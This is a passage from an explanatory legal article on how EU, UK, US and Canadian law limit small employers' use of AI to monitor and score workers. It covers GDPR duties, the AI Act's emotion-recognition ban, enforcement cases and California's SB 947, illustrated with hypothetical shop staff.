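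The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies almost in full to this shop. An EU ban on software that infers workers' emotions also applies. Stricter EU rules for AI that monitors workers don't take effect until December 2027. Most collective rights apply only to businesses with more staff, except in Germany and Italy.

### Finding a lawful reason

Under the GDPR, the owner needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is a poor ground because it must be freely given, and Ben may fear losing shifts if he says no. He could also withdraw it at any time, and the owner would then have to stop scoring him. The employment contract is a poor ground too, because the owner can employ and pay Ben without a score. That usually leaves "legitimate interests". The owner must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the employees'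 own interests don't outweigh it.

Preventing theft and serving customers quickly are legitimate interests, but it is harder to show that the score is necessary. If customers wait too long at lunchtime, the software could count the people waiting without recording who was on shift. If cash is missing, a report of cancelled bills, like the one in the American restaurants, would collect far less data than constant video. The score fails the test if a less intrusive tool would do the job, even if the model is cheap.

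The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and Ben, from the earlier example, can demand a correction. An owner would struggle to argue that a figure nearly three times Ben's actual idle time is necessary for judging him.

Using facial recognition on staff is harder to justify than ordinary filming. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so an employer needs a further legal ground to use it. A shop with eight employees can seldom explain why a key fob or a paper timesheet wouldn't be enough to record their hours.

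### What the owner must tell, write down and delete

Before the scoring starts, the owner has to tell staff what the system records, why, on what legal ground, who receives the data and how long the shop keeps it. A camera sign on the door doesn't give staff this information. If the camera was installed to deter shoplifters, the owner also has to check whether using it to score staff is compatible with that purpose, and tell staff about the change.

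The owner must also write an impact assessment, an analysis of risks and safeguards that the GDPR requires when a use of data is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs and say two are usually enough to require an assessment. The shop has at least three: it monitors people systematically, it scores them, and they are employees, whom the regulators regard as vulnerable because they depend on the employer. For one camera and eight people, the assessment might be only a few pages long, but it must describe the system, explain why the shop needs it, and set out the risks and what the owner will do about them. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the owner must consult the regulator before switching the system on.

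The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping footage. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, expects most camera users to delete recordings within a few days, and to have stronger reasons for keeping them the longer they go beyond 72 hours. The scores need a deletion date too. If the owner gives Ben a warning, it makes sense to keep the relevant clip until any dispute is over, since otherwise neither of them can show what happened.

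Ben can ask for a copy of his scores and of the footage that shows him. The owner normally has a month to reply and can't charge, but may have to blur colleagues and customers. In a 2025 ruling about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that people affected by an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind it, and that a formula alone is not enough. The owner could explain the question put to the model, the ten seconds between frames and how the program adds up the answers, but would find it much harder to explain why the model labelled a particular frame "idle".

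All of these duties apply to a local model too.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissals and pay cuts clearly qualify, while a conversation about a low score probably doesn't. An employer may fully automate decisions with these effects only if doing so is necessary for the contract, a law authorises it, or the worker has given explicit consent. If the employer relies on the contract or consent, the worker must be able to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

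A December 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice makes it much less safe for an owner to try to avoid this by signing every warning personally. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

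A company that sells camera scores to shops is in much the same position as SCHUFA, and the shop owner is in the position of the lender. If the owner dismisses anyone who scores below 50 without watching the footage, the scoring could count as an automated decision, even though the owner signs the dismissal letter. If the owner built the system, no outside company produces the score, and the question is whether the owner really reviews it. The law sets no minimum number of overruled scores, but an owner who has never overruled one will find it hard to prove that the reviews are real. The Domino's store in Texas where managers wrote up every driver who scored below 85 would have had difficulty defending that rule in Europe once drivers lost their work because of it.

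The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit scoring, so labour courts still have to decide how far it applies to employment. It could affect a lot of software, since most tools only advise a manager.

### The €40,000 fine on a French property company

The small French property company that used Time Doctor on home workers' computers failed several of these tests. After employees complained in 2022, the French regulator, the CNIL, inspected the company. Lewis Silkin reports that the CNIL also found two cameras continuously recording pictures and sound in areas where staff worked and took breaks. According to Hogan Lovells, the company could watch the high-definition feed in real time and said the cameras were there to protect its property.

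According to Mooney, writing for the employers' association HR Policy Global, the company said in its defence that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks, that it had told staff orally how the software worked, and that staff could record their hours by hand instead without penalty. Arthur Cox report a period of more than a year, which is hard to reconcile with the company's 11 weeks.

The CNIL rejected the defence. It objected to the idle-time tracking mainly because the software didn't measure working time reliably, the same objection Joanne would raise about her phone calls. Regular screenshots could also capture private messages and passwords. Preventing theft didn't require the company to film and listen to its staff all day.

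The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the articles the company breached:

| GDPR article | What the employer must do | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Collect no more data than necessary | Filmed staff constantly, with sound |
| 6 | Have a lawful ground | Tracked idle time and took screenshots without one |
| 12 and 13 | Inform staff clearly and fully | Told them orally and had no written record of it |
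| 32 | Keep the data secure | Let several people share one administrator account |
| 35 | Write an impact assessment | Wrote none |

Three of the five rows concern steps that would have cost the company little: a written notice, separate passwords and an assessment. But these steps wouldn't have made the system legal, because the company had no lawful ground for tracking its staff this way.

The CNIL took the company's size into account when it set the fine in December 2024. It also published the decision without the company's name. Botchorichvili explains that the CNIL wanted other employees under similar monitoring to hear about the case, but that naming such a small company could have identified its employees. The same objections would apply if an owner had a vision-language model read the screenshots.

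The CNIL had already objected to idle-time tracking in the warehouses of Amazon's French logistics company. One indicator flagged any scanner inactive for ten minutes or more, and another flagged pauses of one to ten minutes. The Law Society of Ireland's *Watching the clock* explains that the CNIL refused to accept legitimate interests as a ground for these indicators, partly because Amazon already had plenty of other data for managing quality and safety. Amazon challenged the decision in court, so it is better evidence of the regulator's reasoning than of settled law.

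### Other fines, and how regulators find out

Even very small employers get fined. Uniontrad, a French translation company with nine employees, filmed staff at their desks, and several of them complained between 2013 and 2017. The CNIL warned the company twice about the rules and then fined it €20,000 in 2019, or more than €2,200 per employee, according to Ius Laboris' *EUR 20,000 penalty imposed for an excessive video monitoring of employees* (2019). Uniontrad would probably have avoided the fine if it had moved its camera after the first warning.

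In France, the CNIL now routinely issues sanctions over workplace cameras. Botchorichvili reports that these cameras accounted for 16 of its 83 sanctions in 2025, with fines of between €5,000 and €100,000. Since 2022, the CNIL has had a simplified procedure for easy cases, in which fines are capped at €20,000 and decisions are not published. JD Supra's *Navigating New CNIL Sanctions* counts eleven such decisions after June 2024, for data protection breaches of any kind, with fines totalling €129,000, or about €11,700 on average.

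The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine, which is not a small firm, €100,000 over hidden cameras. In August 2023, after thefts from its stockrooms, the store installed cameras that were disguised as smoke detectors and could record sound. Employees found them, and the store took them down in September. The regulator learned of the cameras from a newspaper article that November and received a complaint soon afterwards, according to the CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025). French law allows employers to film staff secretly in rare cases, but Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025) explains that the store couldn't show that its cameras were temporary and proportionate.

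In all three cases, the regulator acted on information that originally came from staff. An inspector is unlikely to check unprompted how a sandwich shop's software uses its camera footage. Ben can complain only about monitoring he knows of, and a hidden system may come to light only when the owner dismisses somebody over a score and has to produce evidence. The published fines are therefore a poor guide to how many small employers break the rules.

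### The AI Act's ban on reading emotions

The EU's AI Act adds rules that depend on what a system is for. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to businesses of any size, and covers both the company that sells such a system and the employer who uses it.

The ban covers emotions that software infers from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. If the owner asks a vision-language model whether Ben looks bored or resentful, the shop breaks the law. Asking whether he is smiling is less clear-cut. The act's preamble excludes detecting an obvious expression, but not using that expression to infer how somebody feels. A "friendliness score" based on smiles would therefore be risky. Counting the words "thank you" in a transcript isn't emotion recognition, though the GDPR still applies.

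The exceptions are narrow. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission limited "safety" to the protection of life and health, so an owner can't scan cashiers for nervousness to catch thieves. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions under the act, so a courier firm may use a camera that detects a drowsy driver. That doesn't settle whether the firm may hold the drowsiness against the driver.

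The AI Act caps a small employer's fine for this at €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A sandwich shop that takes €600,000 a year could be fined at most €42,000. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, so in theory the same shop could be fined €20 million. In practice, regulators scale fines to the firm, as the French cases show.

### High-risk systems from December 2027

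The AI Act also has a class of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but come with extra duties. It includes AI meant for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the member states adopted on 8 July 2026, delayed them for this group until 2 December 2027.

The EU delayed them largely because the technical standards were late. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

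Under the amended act, a system on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 has to comply with the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. A shop that starts scoring staff in November 2027 and doesn't change the system could therefore stay outside those rules indefinitely. Subscribers are less likely to benefit, because vendors update their products often. It is unclear whether replacing one open-weight model with a better one would count as a significant change.

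The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the best indication of what belongs in the class. They are a draft from May 2026, and the Commission could still change them. Applied to the sandwich shop, they would work out roughly like this:

| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores each employee's speed or idle time | Yes |
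| Ranks staff by punctuality and ratings and gives the best shifts to those at the top | Yes |
| Watches the till and the stockroom only to prevent theft | No |
| Warns Ben, and nobody else, that he is about to hand over the wrong order | No |
| Compiles clock-in times that staff entered themselves into a monthly report | Exempt |

The second row closely follows the Commission's example of a retail scheduler. The third row applies only while the owner uses the system for nothing else. If the owner starts searching the theft footage for cashiers using their phones, that use falls into the high-risk class. The fourth row is a practical alternative for a small firm, and staff may mind it less.

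A system is still high-risk if a human makes the final decision, because the European Commission classifies it by its purpose. The AI Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, counts behavioural scoring as profiling, so a vendor would struggle to claim the exemption for a system that scores staff.

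From December 2027, an employer who buys such a system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must also inform affected workers and any representatives before using it. In the sandwich shop, the owner will have to oversee the system and may know less about the software than the law seems to require.

Simple programs may fall outside the AI Act. A timer that marks a worker as idle after three minutes without a keystroke follows a fixed rule and probably isn't AI in the legal sense. The software in the French case might not have counted as AI either, but the GDPR was enough to stop it.

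### When the owner becomes the provider

The heaviest duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that makes the system. But Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that a provider can be anyone who develops a system or has one developed. The act also covers systems put into service for one's own use. If the owner downloads an open-weight model, writes a program that sends it camera frames, and uses its answers to score staff, the shop very probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

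A court is unlikely to accept that a shop is not the provider of a script it wrote itself just because the script has no name, even though the definition refers to putting a system into service "under its own name or trademark". On that reading, self-built systems would have no provider at all, and the most home-made scores would escape the rules on accuracy and testing. The open-source exemption does not help the shop either, because it ends once somebody puts a system into service for a high-risk purpose.

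An owner can also become a provider without writing any code. If a vendor sells camera software for spotting shoplifters and the owner uses it to rate cashiers, the owner has changed its purpose to a high-risk one and becomes its provider. Under the 2026 changes, the vendor normally has to help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. Careful vendors will include that restriction in their terms.

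A provider must manage risks, check the quality of any training or test data, write technical documentation, test the system's accuracy, and design it so that a person can oversee it. It must then assess whether the system conforms to the act, apply the CE mark, and register the system in an EU database. For worker monitoring, the provider can do the assessment itself, so the shop needn't pay an outside auditor. The European Union has also promised small firms a simplified documentation form and lets them scale their quality management to their size.

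Even so, this is a lot of work for a system that saves the owner little money. The act also requires a written agreement between the provider and the model's supplier, and its exception for free open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. A sandwich shop that downloads Gemma is unlikely to get Google to sign such an agreement. A law-abiding owner therefore has a strong reason to buy a finished product.

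### Private messages and hidden cameras

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain, has ruled on workplace monitoring under the right to private life. Its judgments bind states, whose courts must weigh a worker's privacy against the employer's interests.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, used a Yahoo Messenger account he had opened for work. In 2007 his employer recorded his messages for about a week and confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on private use of company equipment. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found, by 11 votes to 6, that the Romanian courts hadn't protected him properly. They hadn't established whether he knew in advance that his employer could read the contents of his messages, or whether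 a less intrusive method would have been enough.

The judges said national courts should examine advance notice, how far the monitoring goes, the employer's reasons, less intrusive alternatives, the consequences for the worker, and safeguards. A ban on private messages therefore doesn't entitle an owner to have a language model read all of them.

In *López Ribalda* (2019), the court sided with the employer by 14 votes to 3. A Spanish supermarket manager had noticed in 2009 that the stock didn't match the sales, with monthly gaps that grew from about €8,000 to nearly €25,000. The manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones above the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days of filming, the supermarket dismissed 14 employees for theft. The court accepted the hidden filming because the losses were serious, the suspicion was reasonable, the tills were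 open to the public, few people saw the footage, and the filming stopped once the supermarket had identified who was responsible.

The court added that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify secret filming. An owner who is losing €20,000 a month might be able to defend ten days of hidden cameras, but secretly and permanently scoring every employee's idle time is very different from that case.

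### Which rules depend on the number of staff

The GDPR exempts employers with fewer than 250 staff from keeping a formal register of how they use personal data, but only if the use is occasional and unlikely to put anyone at risk. Daily scoring meets neither condition, so the shop needs the register too.

| Rule | Size limit | Does it apply to eight employees? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: lawful ground, notice, impact assessment, deletion, access, automated decisions | None | Yes |
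| GDPR: register of data uses | 250, with exceptions | Yes, for regular monitoring |
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions | None | Yes |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | None, but simpler paperwork | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Germany: works council | 5 | Only if staff elect one |
| France: elected staff committee | 11 | No |
| EU: general information and consultation | 50 in the firm or 20 at one site | No |
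| Italy: union agreement or official permit for monitoring equipment | None | Yes |

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, if at least three of them are eligible to stand. In a shop of eight, the council would have one member. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and an arbitration panel decides if the two can't agree. The council can also call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. But few very small workplaces have a council, and the employer has no duty to set one up.

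Italy's rule applies whether or not workers have elected representatives. Since 1970, employers there have needed an agreement with workplace union representatives before installing equipment that can be used to monitor staff remotely. If there are no representatives or the talks fail, they need a permit from the labour inspectorate. Breaking the rule can be a crime. Employers may install such equipment only for organisational or production needs, safety, or protecting property, so an Italian shop could get a permit for a camera to prevent theft but probably not for one meant to score Ben. The rule exempts the tools workers use to do their jobs and devices that record attendance.

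For a staff of eight, the Italian approach has an advantage over the German and EU ones because an outsider reviews the system before the owner switches it on, and no employee has to take the first step against the owner. However, the review takes up the inspectorate's time and makes honest owners wait.

Involving workers need not make a tool less useful. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of their jobs. Three firms is a small sample, but an owner with eight employees could hold such a consultation in an informal conversation.

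### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, asks much the same of the shop as a French or German regulator would. The owner needs a clear purpose and a lawful ground, which will rarely be consent, and should choose the least intrusive means. The ICO also expects employers to ask for workers' views unless there is a good reason not to. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime, and says home workers can expect more privacy than office workers.

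The ICO applied the necessity test strictly to Serco Leisure. The company and related trusts had used face recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. In February 2024 the ICO ordered them to stop and to delete the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep, but it did not fine them. Serco hadn't shown why cheaper and less intrusive methods, such as ID cards or fobs, wouldn't work, and it hadn't offered staff a clear alternative. A coffee shop where the owner can see who has arrived would have an even weaker case than Serco for scanning faces to prevent false clock-ins.

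British law on automated decisions has since moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with conditional permission, and its rules on this took effect in February 2026. An employer can now let software alone make a serious decision about a worker on most lawful grounds, including legitimate interests. The employer must tell the worker about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The older, stricter approach still applies to specially protected data, such as health records or biometric data used for identification.

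A shop in Lille would need one of the narrow exceptions in Article 22 to let its software withhold Ben's bonus, while a shop in Leeds would mainly have to give him a proper way to object afterwards. The British act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so clicking "approve" on every score doesn't count as a human decision in Britain, just as it doesn't in the EU. The Leeds shop still has to show that it needs the score, and employment law on dismissals and wage deductions still applies, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

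Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Software that claims to read a worker's mood isn't automatically illegal there, but an employer using it would have to convince the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that such doubtful readings were necessary and accurate.

### The proposed EU law on algorithmic management

Several unions and academics consider these rules insufficient because most of them protect data, not working conditions. Aloisi and De Stefano write that a system can satisfy data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. If the owner of the sandwich shop tells everyone about the scores, deletes footage on time and then demands 40 sandwiches an hour, the GDPR offers little help. The EU's Platform Work Directive has rules on algorithmic management that deal with this more directly, but they protect only people who work through platforms such as delivery apps.

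On 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law covering other workers as well. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026), and has taken up the subject in a planned Quality Jobs Act. The first round of consultation drew responses from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations. A second round ran until 28 September 2026 and covered making automated decisions more transparent and protecting workers from excessive monitoring, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

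The Commission had still not published a proposal at the end of November 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to have one adopted in early December. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. Pape's (2026) briefing for the Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act*, cautions that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas it consulted on, which also include subcontracting and heat at work.

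In January, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for binding legislation on algorithmic management. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the ETUC said when the second consultation opened in July that the Commission had picked the right issues but that its plans weren't ambitious enough, and that non-binding measures wouldn't change anything. SMEunited, which represents small-business associations, argues instead that the GDPR and the AI Act already deal with the risks and that small employers need time to apply existing law before more is added.

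Both sides have a point about the sandwich shop. Its owner already has more legal duties than most employers of eight people will read about, and the French cases suggest that breaches of existing law go unpunished because nobody reports them. But adoption is spreading. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Most of the size range surveyed is well above eight employees.

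Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to require risk assessments, guarantee an independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over such systems before employers introduce them. Bargaining would do little for Ben, who has no union at work. An independent review could help him more, but somebody from outside the shop would have to do it, because nobody else there is senior enough to review the owner's decision.

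Any new rules the Commission proposes will take years to apply to small businesses. It proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If new rules for ordinary workplaces took as long, they would apply from about the end of 2031.

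## Limits under United States and Canadian law

No federal law in the United States covers workplace monitoring as a whole. A café owner in Ohio who wants AI to score nine baristas doesn't need a legal ground or an impact assessment. The limits come from state laws and from older federal laws on wiretapping, discrimination, labour rights and credit reports, some of which don't apply to a firm that small. From July 2027, California, which has gone further than most states, will bar employers of any size from disciplining or dismissing anyone solely because of a score. Canadian rules vary by province, and Ontario mainly requires employers with at least 25 staff to describe their monitoring in writing.

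### What federal law allows

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans intercepting calls, emails and conversations, but two exceptions cover most workplaces. The first is consent from one party, which employers usually get through a line in the staff handbook. The second lets a business listen in on its own phones in the ordinary course of its work. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employer could listen to a sales call on this basis but had to stop once it was clear that the call was personal. Software that transcribes every call in full will transcribe personal calls too, so an owner who uses it should get consent.

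Another part of the act protects stored messages but lets the provider of an email service read the messages stored there. An owner can therefore have a language model read the firm's own mailboxes, but may not break into a worker's private Gmail account.

The act protects communications, so it doesn't cover a silent camera above the counter, but an owner who uses a hidden microphone to record two baristas talking could violate it. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. An owner in one of those states who records phone calls has to tell the customer as well as the employee.

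Two other federal laws affect particular uses of monitoring software. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers, whatever their size, from using lie detectors, which it defines to include voice stress analysers. An owner who asked AI to judge from a barista's voice whether she was lying about missing cash could well break this law. Federal wage rules count breaks of up to about 20 minutes as working time. If software deletes every ten-minute idle period from the timesheets, as some products can, the owner risks a claim for unpaid wages, often under state law.

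### Discrimination laws start at 15 or 20 employees

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act apply to employers with at least 15 employees, and the federal law against age discrimination applies to those with at least 20. Part-time staff count towards these numbers if they are on the payroll for at least 20 weeks in the current or previous year.

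Suppose a worker gets a warning because a speech recogniser mishears her accent. At a drive-through with 16 employees, she could argue that the software disadvantages people of her national origin, even if nobody intended it to. At a café with nine employees, she would have no such federal claim. An 1866 civil rights law bans intentional race discrimination by employers of any size, but it does not cover a speech recogniser's unintended errors.

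State laws close much of this gap. California's discrimination law applies to employers with at least five employees, and the New York and Illinois laws apply to those with at least one. California's rules on automated decision systems under its discrimination law took effect on 1 October 2025, according to K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update for 2026*. A California owner with five employees can be liable if a scoring tool discriminates, even if an outside company made the tool.

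Federal agencies, meanwhile, now pay less attention to the subject. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, removed its guidance on AI from its website in January 2025. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, the kind that software is most likely to cause. The statutes didn't change, and workers can still sue.

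### Complaining as a group

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. If two baristas ask the owner to turn off the idle timer, the owner cannot legally dismiss them for asking. The law also protects a single barista who speaks for her colleagues or tries to get them to act, but it may not protect one who speaks only about her own score.

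The National Labor Relations Act sets no minimum number of employees. But the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, normally takes cases against shops and restaurants only if their sales are at least $500,000 a year. A café with sales of $8,000 a week ($416,000 a year) would fall below that threshold.

In an October 2022 memo, the board's chief lawyer, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed that the board go further and presume monitoring illegal if, taken as a whole, it would discourage a reasonable employee from organising. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The board had never adopted the proposal, so the withdrawal did not remove any existing protection for workers.

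### Bought scores and home-made scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 also covers companies that collect or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them to employers. Before using such a report, an employer of any size must tell the worker in writing and get her permission. Before punishing her over it, the employer must give her a copy so that she can dispute mistakes. A driving score might fall under the act if an app company gathers the data from drivers' phones and sells the results to pizza shops.

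An owner who calculates a score from the shop's own records has none of these duties, because the act regulates reports from outsiders. If a café owner uses a local model to score a barista from the café's camera footage, the barista has no right under the act to see the score, even if it is less accurate than one the owner could have bought.

Monitoring subscriptions fall between the two. A vendor that only runs calculations on the café's own data can argue that it supplies a tool rather than a report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a broader view in October 2024, when it said that a company could count as a reporting agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. A court could still read the act that way, but a small vendor now has less reason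 to worry that the bureau will.

### Notice laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware

Three states require private employers of any size to tell staff about electronic monitoring.

| State | What the law covers | What the employer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Phone calls, email and internet use | Give written notice at hiring, get it acknowledged, and post a notice | $500, rising to $3,000 for repeat violations |
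| Connecticut | Most electronic monitoring on the employer's premises | Give written notice in advance and post it | $500, rising to $3,000 |
| Delaware | Phone calls, email and internet use | Show a notice each day of use, or get one notice acknowledged | $100 |

These laws let an employer monitor staff once they know about it. Fisher Phillips' *The 3 Biggest Concerns for California Employers About Sweeping Employee Surveillance Bill* (2025), a law firm's alert, notes that they don't prohibit monitoring outright. An owner in Buffalo with nine employees could score their screen activity all day once all nine had signed a notice. Connecticut also allows monitoring without notice if the employer has reasonable grounds to believe that staff are breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence of it.

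Staff who receive a notice at least learn that the software exists, but New York doesn't require the notice to explain how the software calculates scores or what happens to workers who score low.

### Face scans in Illinois

Workers in Illinois have much stronger legal protection. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private employer to get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. Workers can sue without showing that the violation harmed them. They can claim $1,000 if the employer was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or broke the law intentionally, plus legal fees.

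Suppose a Chicago café with nine staff uses face recognition to record attendance and never asks for a release. Each person clocks in and out on 250 days a year. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, which would have exposed the café to as much as $4.5 million for one year (9 workers × 500 scans × $1,000). The legislature changed this in August 2024, so each worker can now recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. The café would owe $9,000, or $45,000 if it was reckless.

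The law is easy to obey. Employers must ask workers for a signed release before installing face scanners, but they can make signing it a condition of the job, so workers have little say. A European regulator would not regard that as free consent.

Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about promotion, discipline or dismissal. The rule applies even to businesses with only one employee.

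### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required employers to take reasonable care that AI didn't discriminate in important decisions, including those about jobs. Employers with fewer than 50 employees wouldn't have had to write a risk policy or an impact assessment if they used the system as its maker intended and didn't train it on their own data, but they would still have had to tell people about the system. An owner who trained a model on the shop's own footage would have lost the exemption. Similarly, an owner who builds a system in the EU can take on the duties of a provider.

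Colorado's original law never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027. A small employer in Denver should therefore read the new law rather than rely on the old one's exemption.

### California's limit on dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on monitoring and automated decisions at work. The most important is SB 947, whose supporters call it the No Robo Bosses Act. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and has four main rules for employers:

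- They may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated decision system.
- If they rely primarily on such a system, they must have a human corroborate the decision.
- If the reviewer can't corroborate the software's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, they may not use it for the decision.
- If they relied primarily on the system, they must tell the worker so in writing when they announce the decision, and describe the data it used about her if she asks.

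The law also bans employers from using these systems to infer a worker's protected status, such as a disability or religion, or to predict that she will exercise a legal right and then punish her for it.

An automated decision system is any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI that produces a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, to help or replace human judgement. Calculators and databases don't count. The law firm CDF notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the definition isn't limited to products sold as AI, and that the law applies to employers of any size. The software behind Joanne's productivity score would probably qualify if her lettings agency were in California, although it mostly counts minutes.

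The definition of an employer is also broad. It includes anyone who indirectly controls a worker's wages, hours or working conditions. If a pizza brand required its franchisees to suspend drivers who scored below 85, a driver's lawyer could argue that the brand was an employer too.

### A café's attendance software

Maya works in a café in Sacramento with eight colleagues. Its attendance software compares clock-in times with the schedule and gives each employee a reliability score. In August 2027, the software reports that Maya was late for eight of her last 40 shifts, scores her 58 out of 100 and recommends dismissal.

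The owner looks through old text messages and finds that on five of those eight days Maya had permission to start late. Nobody had changed the rota. She was really late three times, so the recommendation rests on inaccurate information and the owner may not use it. The law's effect on the case depends on what the owner does:

| What the owner does | Does SB 947 allow it? |
|---|---|
| Clicks "approve" without checking anything | No |
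| Finds the five mistakes but dismisses Maya because of the score | No |
| Finds that all eight late arrivals were real, dismisses Maya and gives her the written notice | Yes |
| Dismisses her mainly over customer complaints, with the score as a minor factor | Yes, and no notice is necessary |
| Reads a plain list of clock-in times and decides without a score | Yes, because a list of data isn't an automated decision system |

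SB 947 protects Maya from a decision based on an unchecked score, but the owner could still dismiss her over the three real late arrivals. Like nearly all American workers, she can lose her job for any reason that isn't illegal, or for no reason.

The check may be weak. The reviewer can use the same data that produced the score, and the law doesn't prevent the owner from being the reviewer. If the owner had only compared the clock-in times with the uncorrected rota, all eight late arrivals would have looked real. The text messages helped because they contained information the software didn't have.

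The law also leaves the words "solely", "primarily" and "disciplinary" undefined. An owner who cuts Maya from five shifts a week to two because of her score might call it scheduling, even though Maya would consider it punishment. A court or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces most of California's employment law, will have to decide.

Once it is clear that an employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules, which helps workers considerably. This provision mentions "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions but not dismissals, apparently because the wording was left over from an earlier draft. An owner would still be wise to keep a dated note of what the review covered.

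### What a violation costs

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the owner of Maya's café approved her dismissal without checking it, gave her no notice and refused to describe her data, that might count as three violations, or $1,500, which is two and a half weeks of her wages at $20 an hour for 30 hours a week. The owner faces a larger risk from other remedies. CDF lists reinstatement among the possible remedies, and a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

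Maya can't sue under SB 947 herself. The Labor Commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, and there is no private right of action, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. Her lawyer might instead try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for many of the penalties that the state could collect under its Labor Code. SB 947 is part of that code, but courts haven't yet had to decide whether employees can use the Act to enforce it.

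### Emotions and bathrooms

California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous system. Californian laws normally start on 1 January of the following year, according to the law firm alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) sets no other date.

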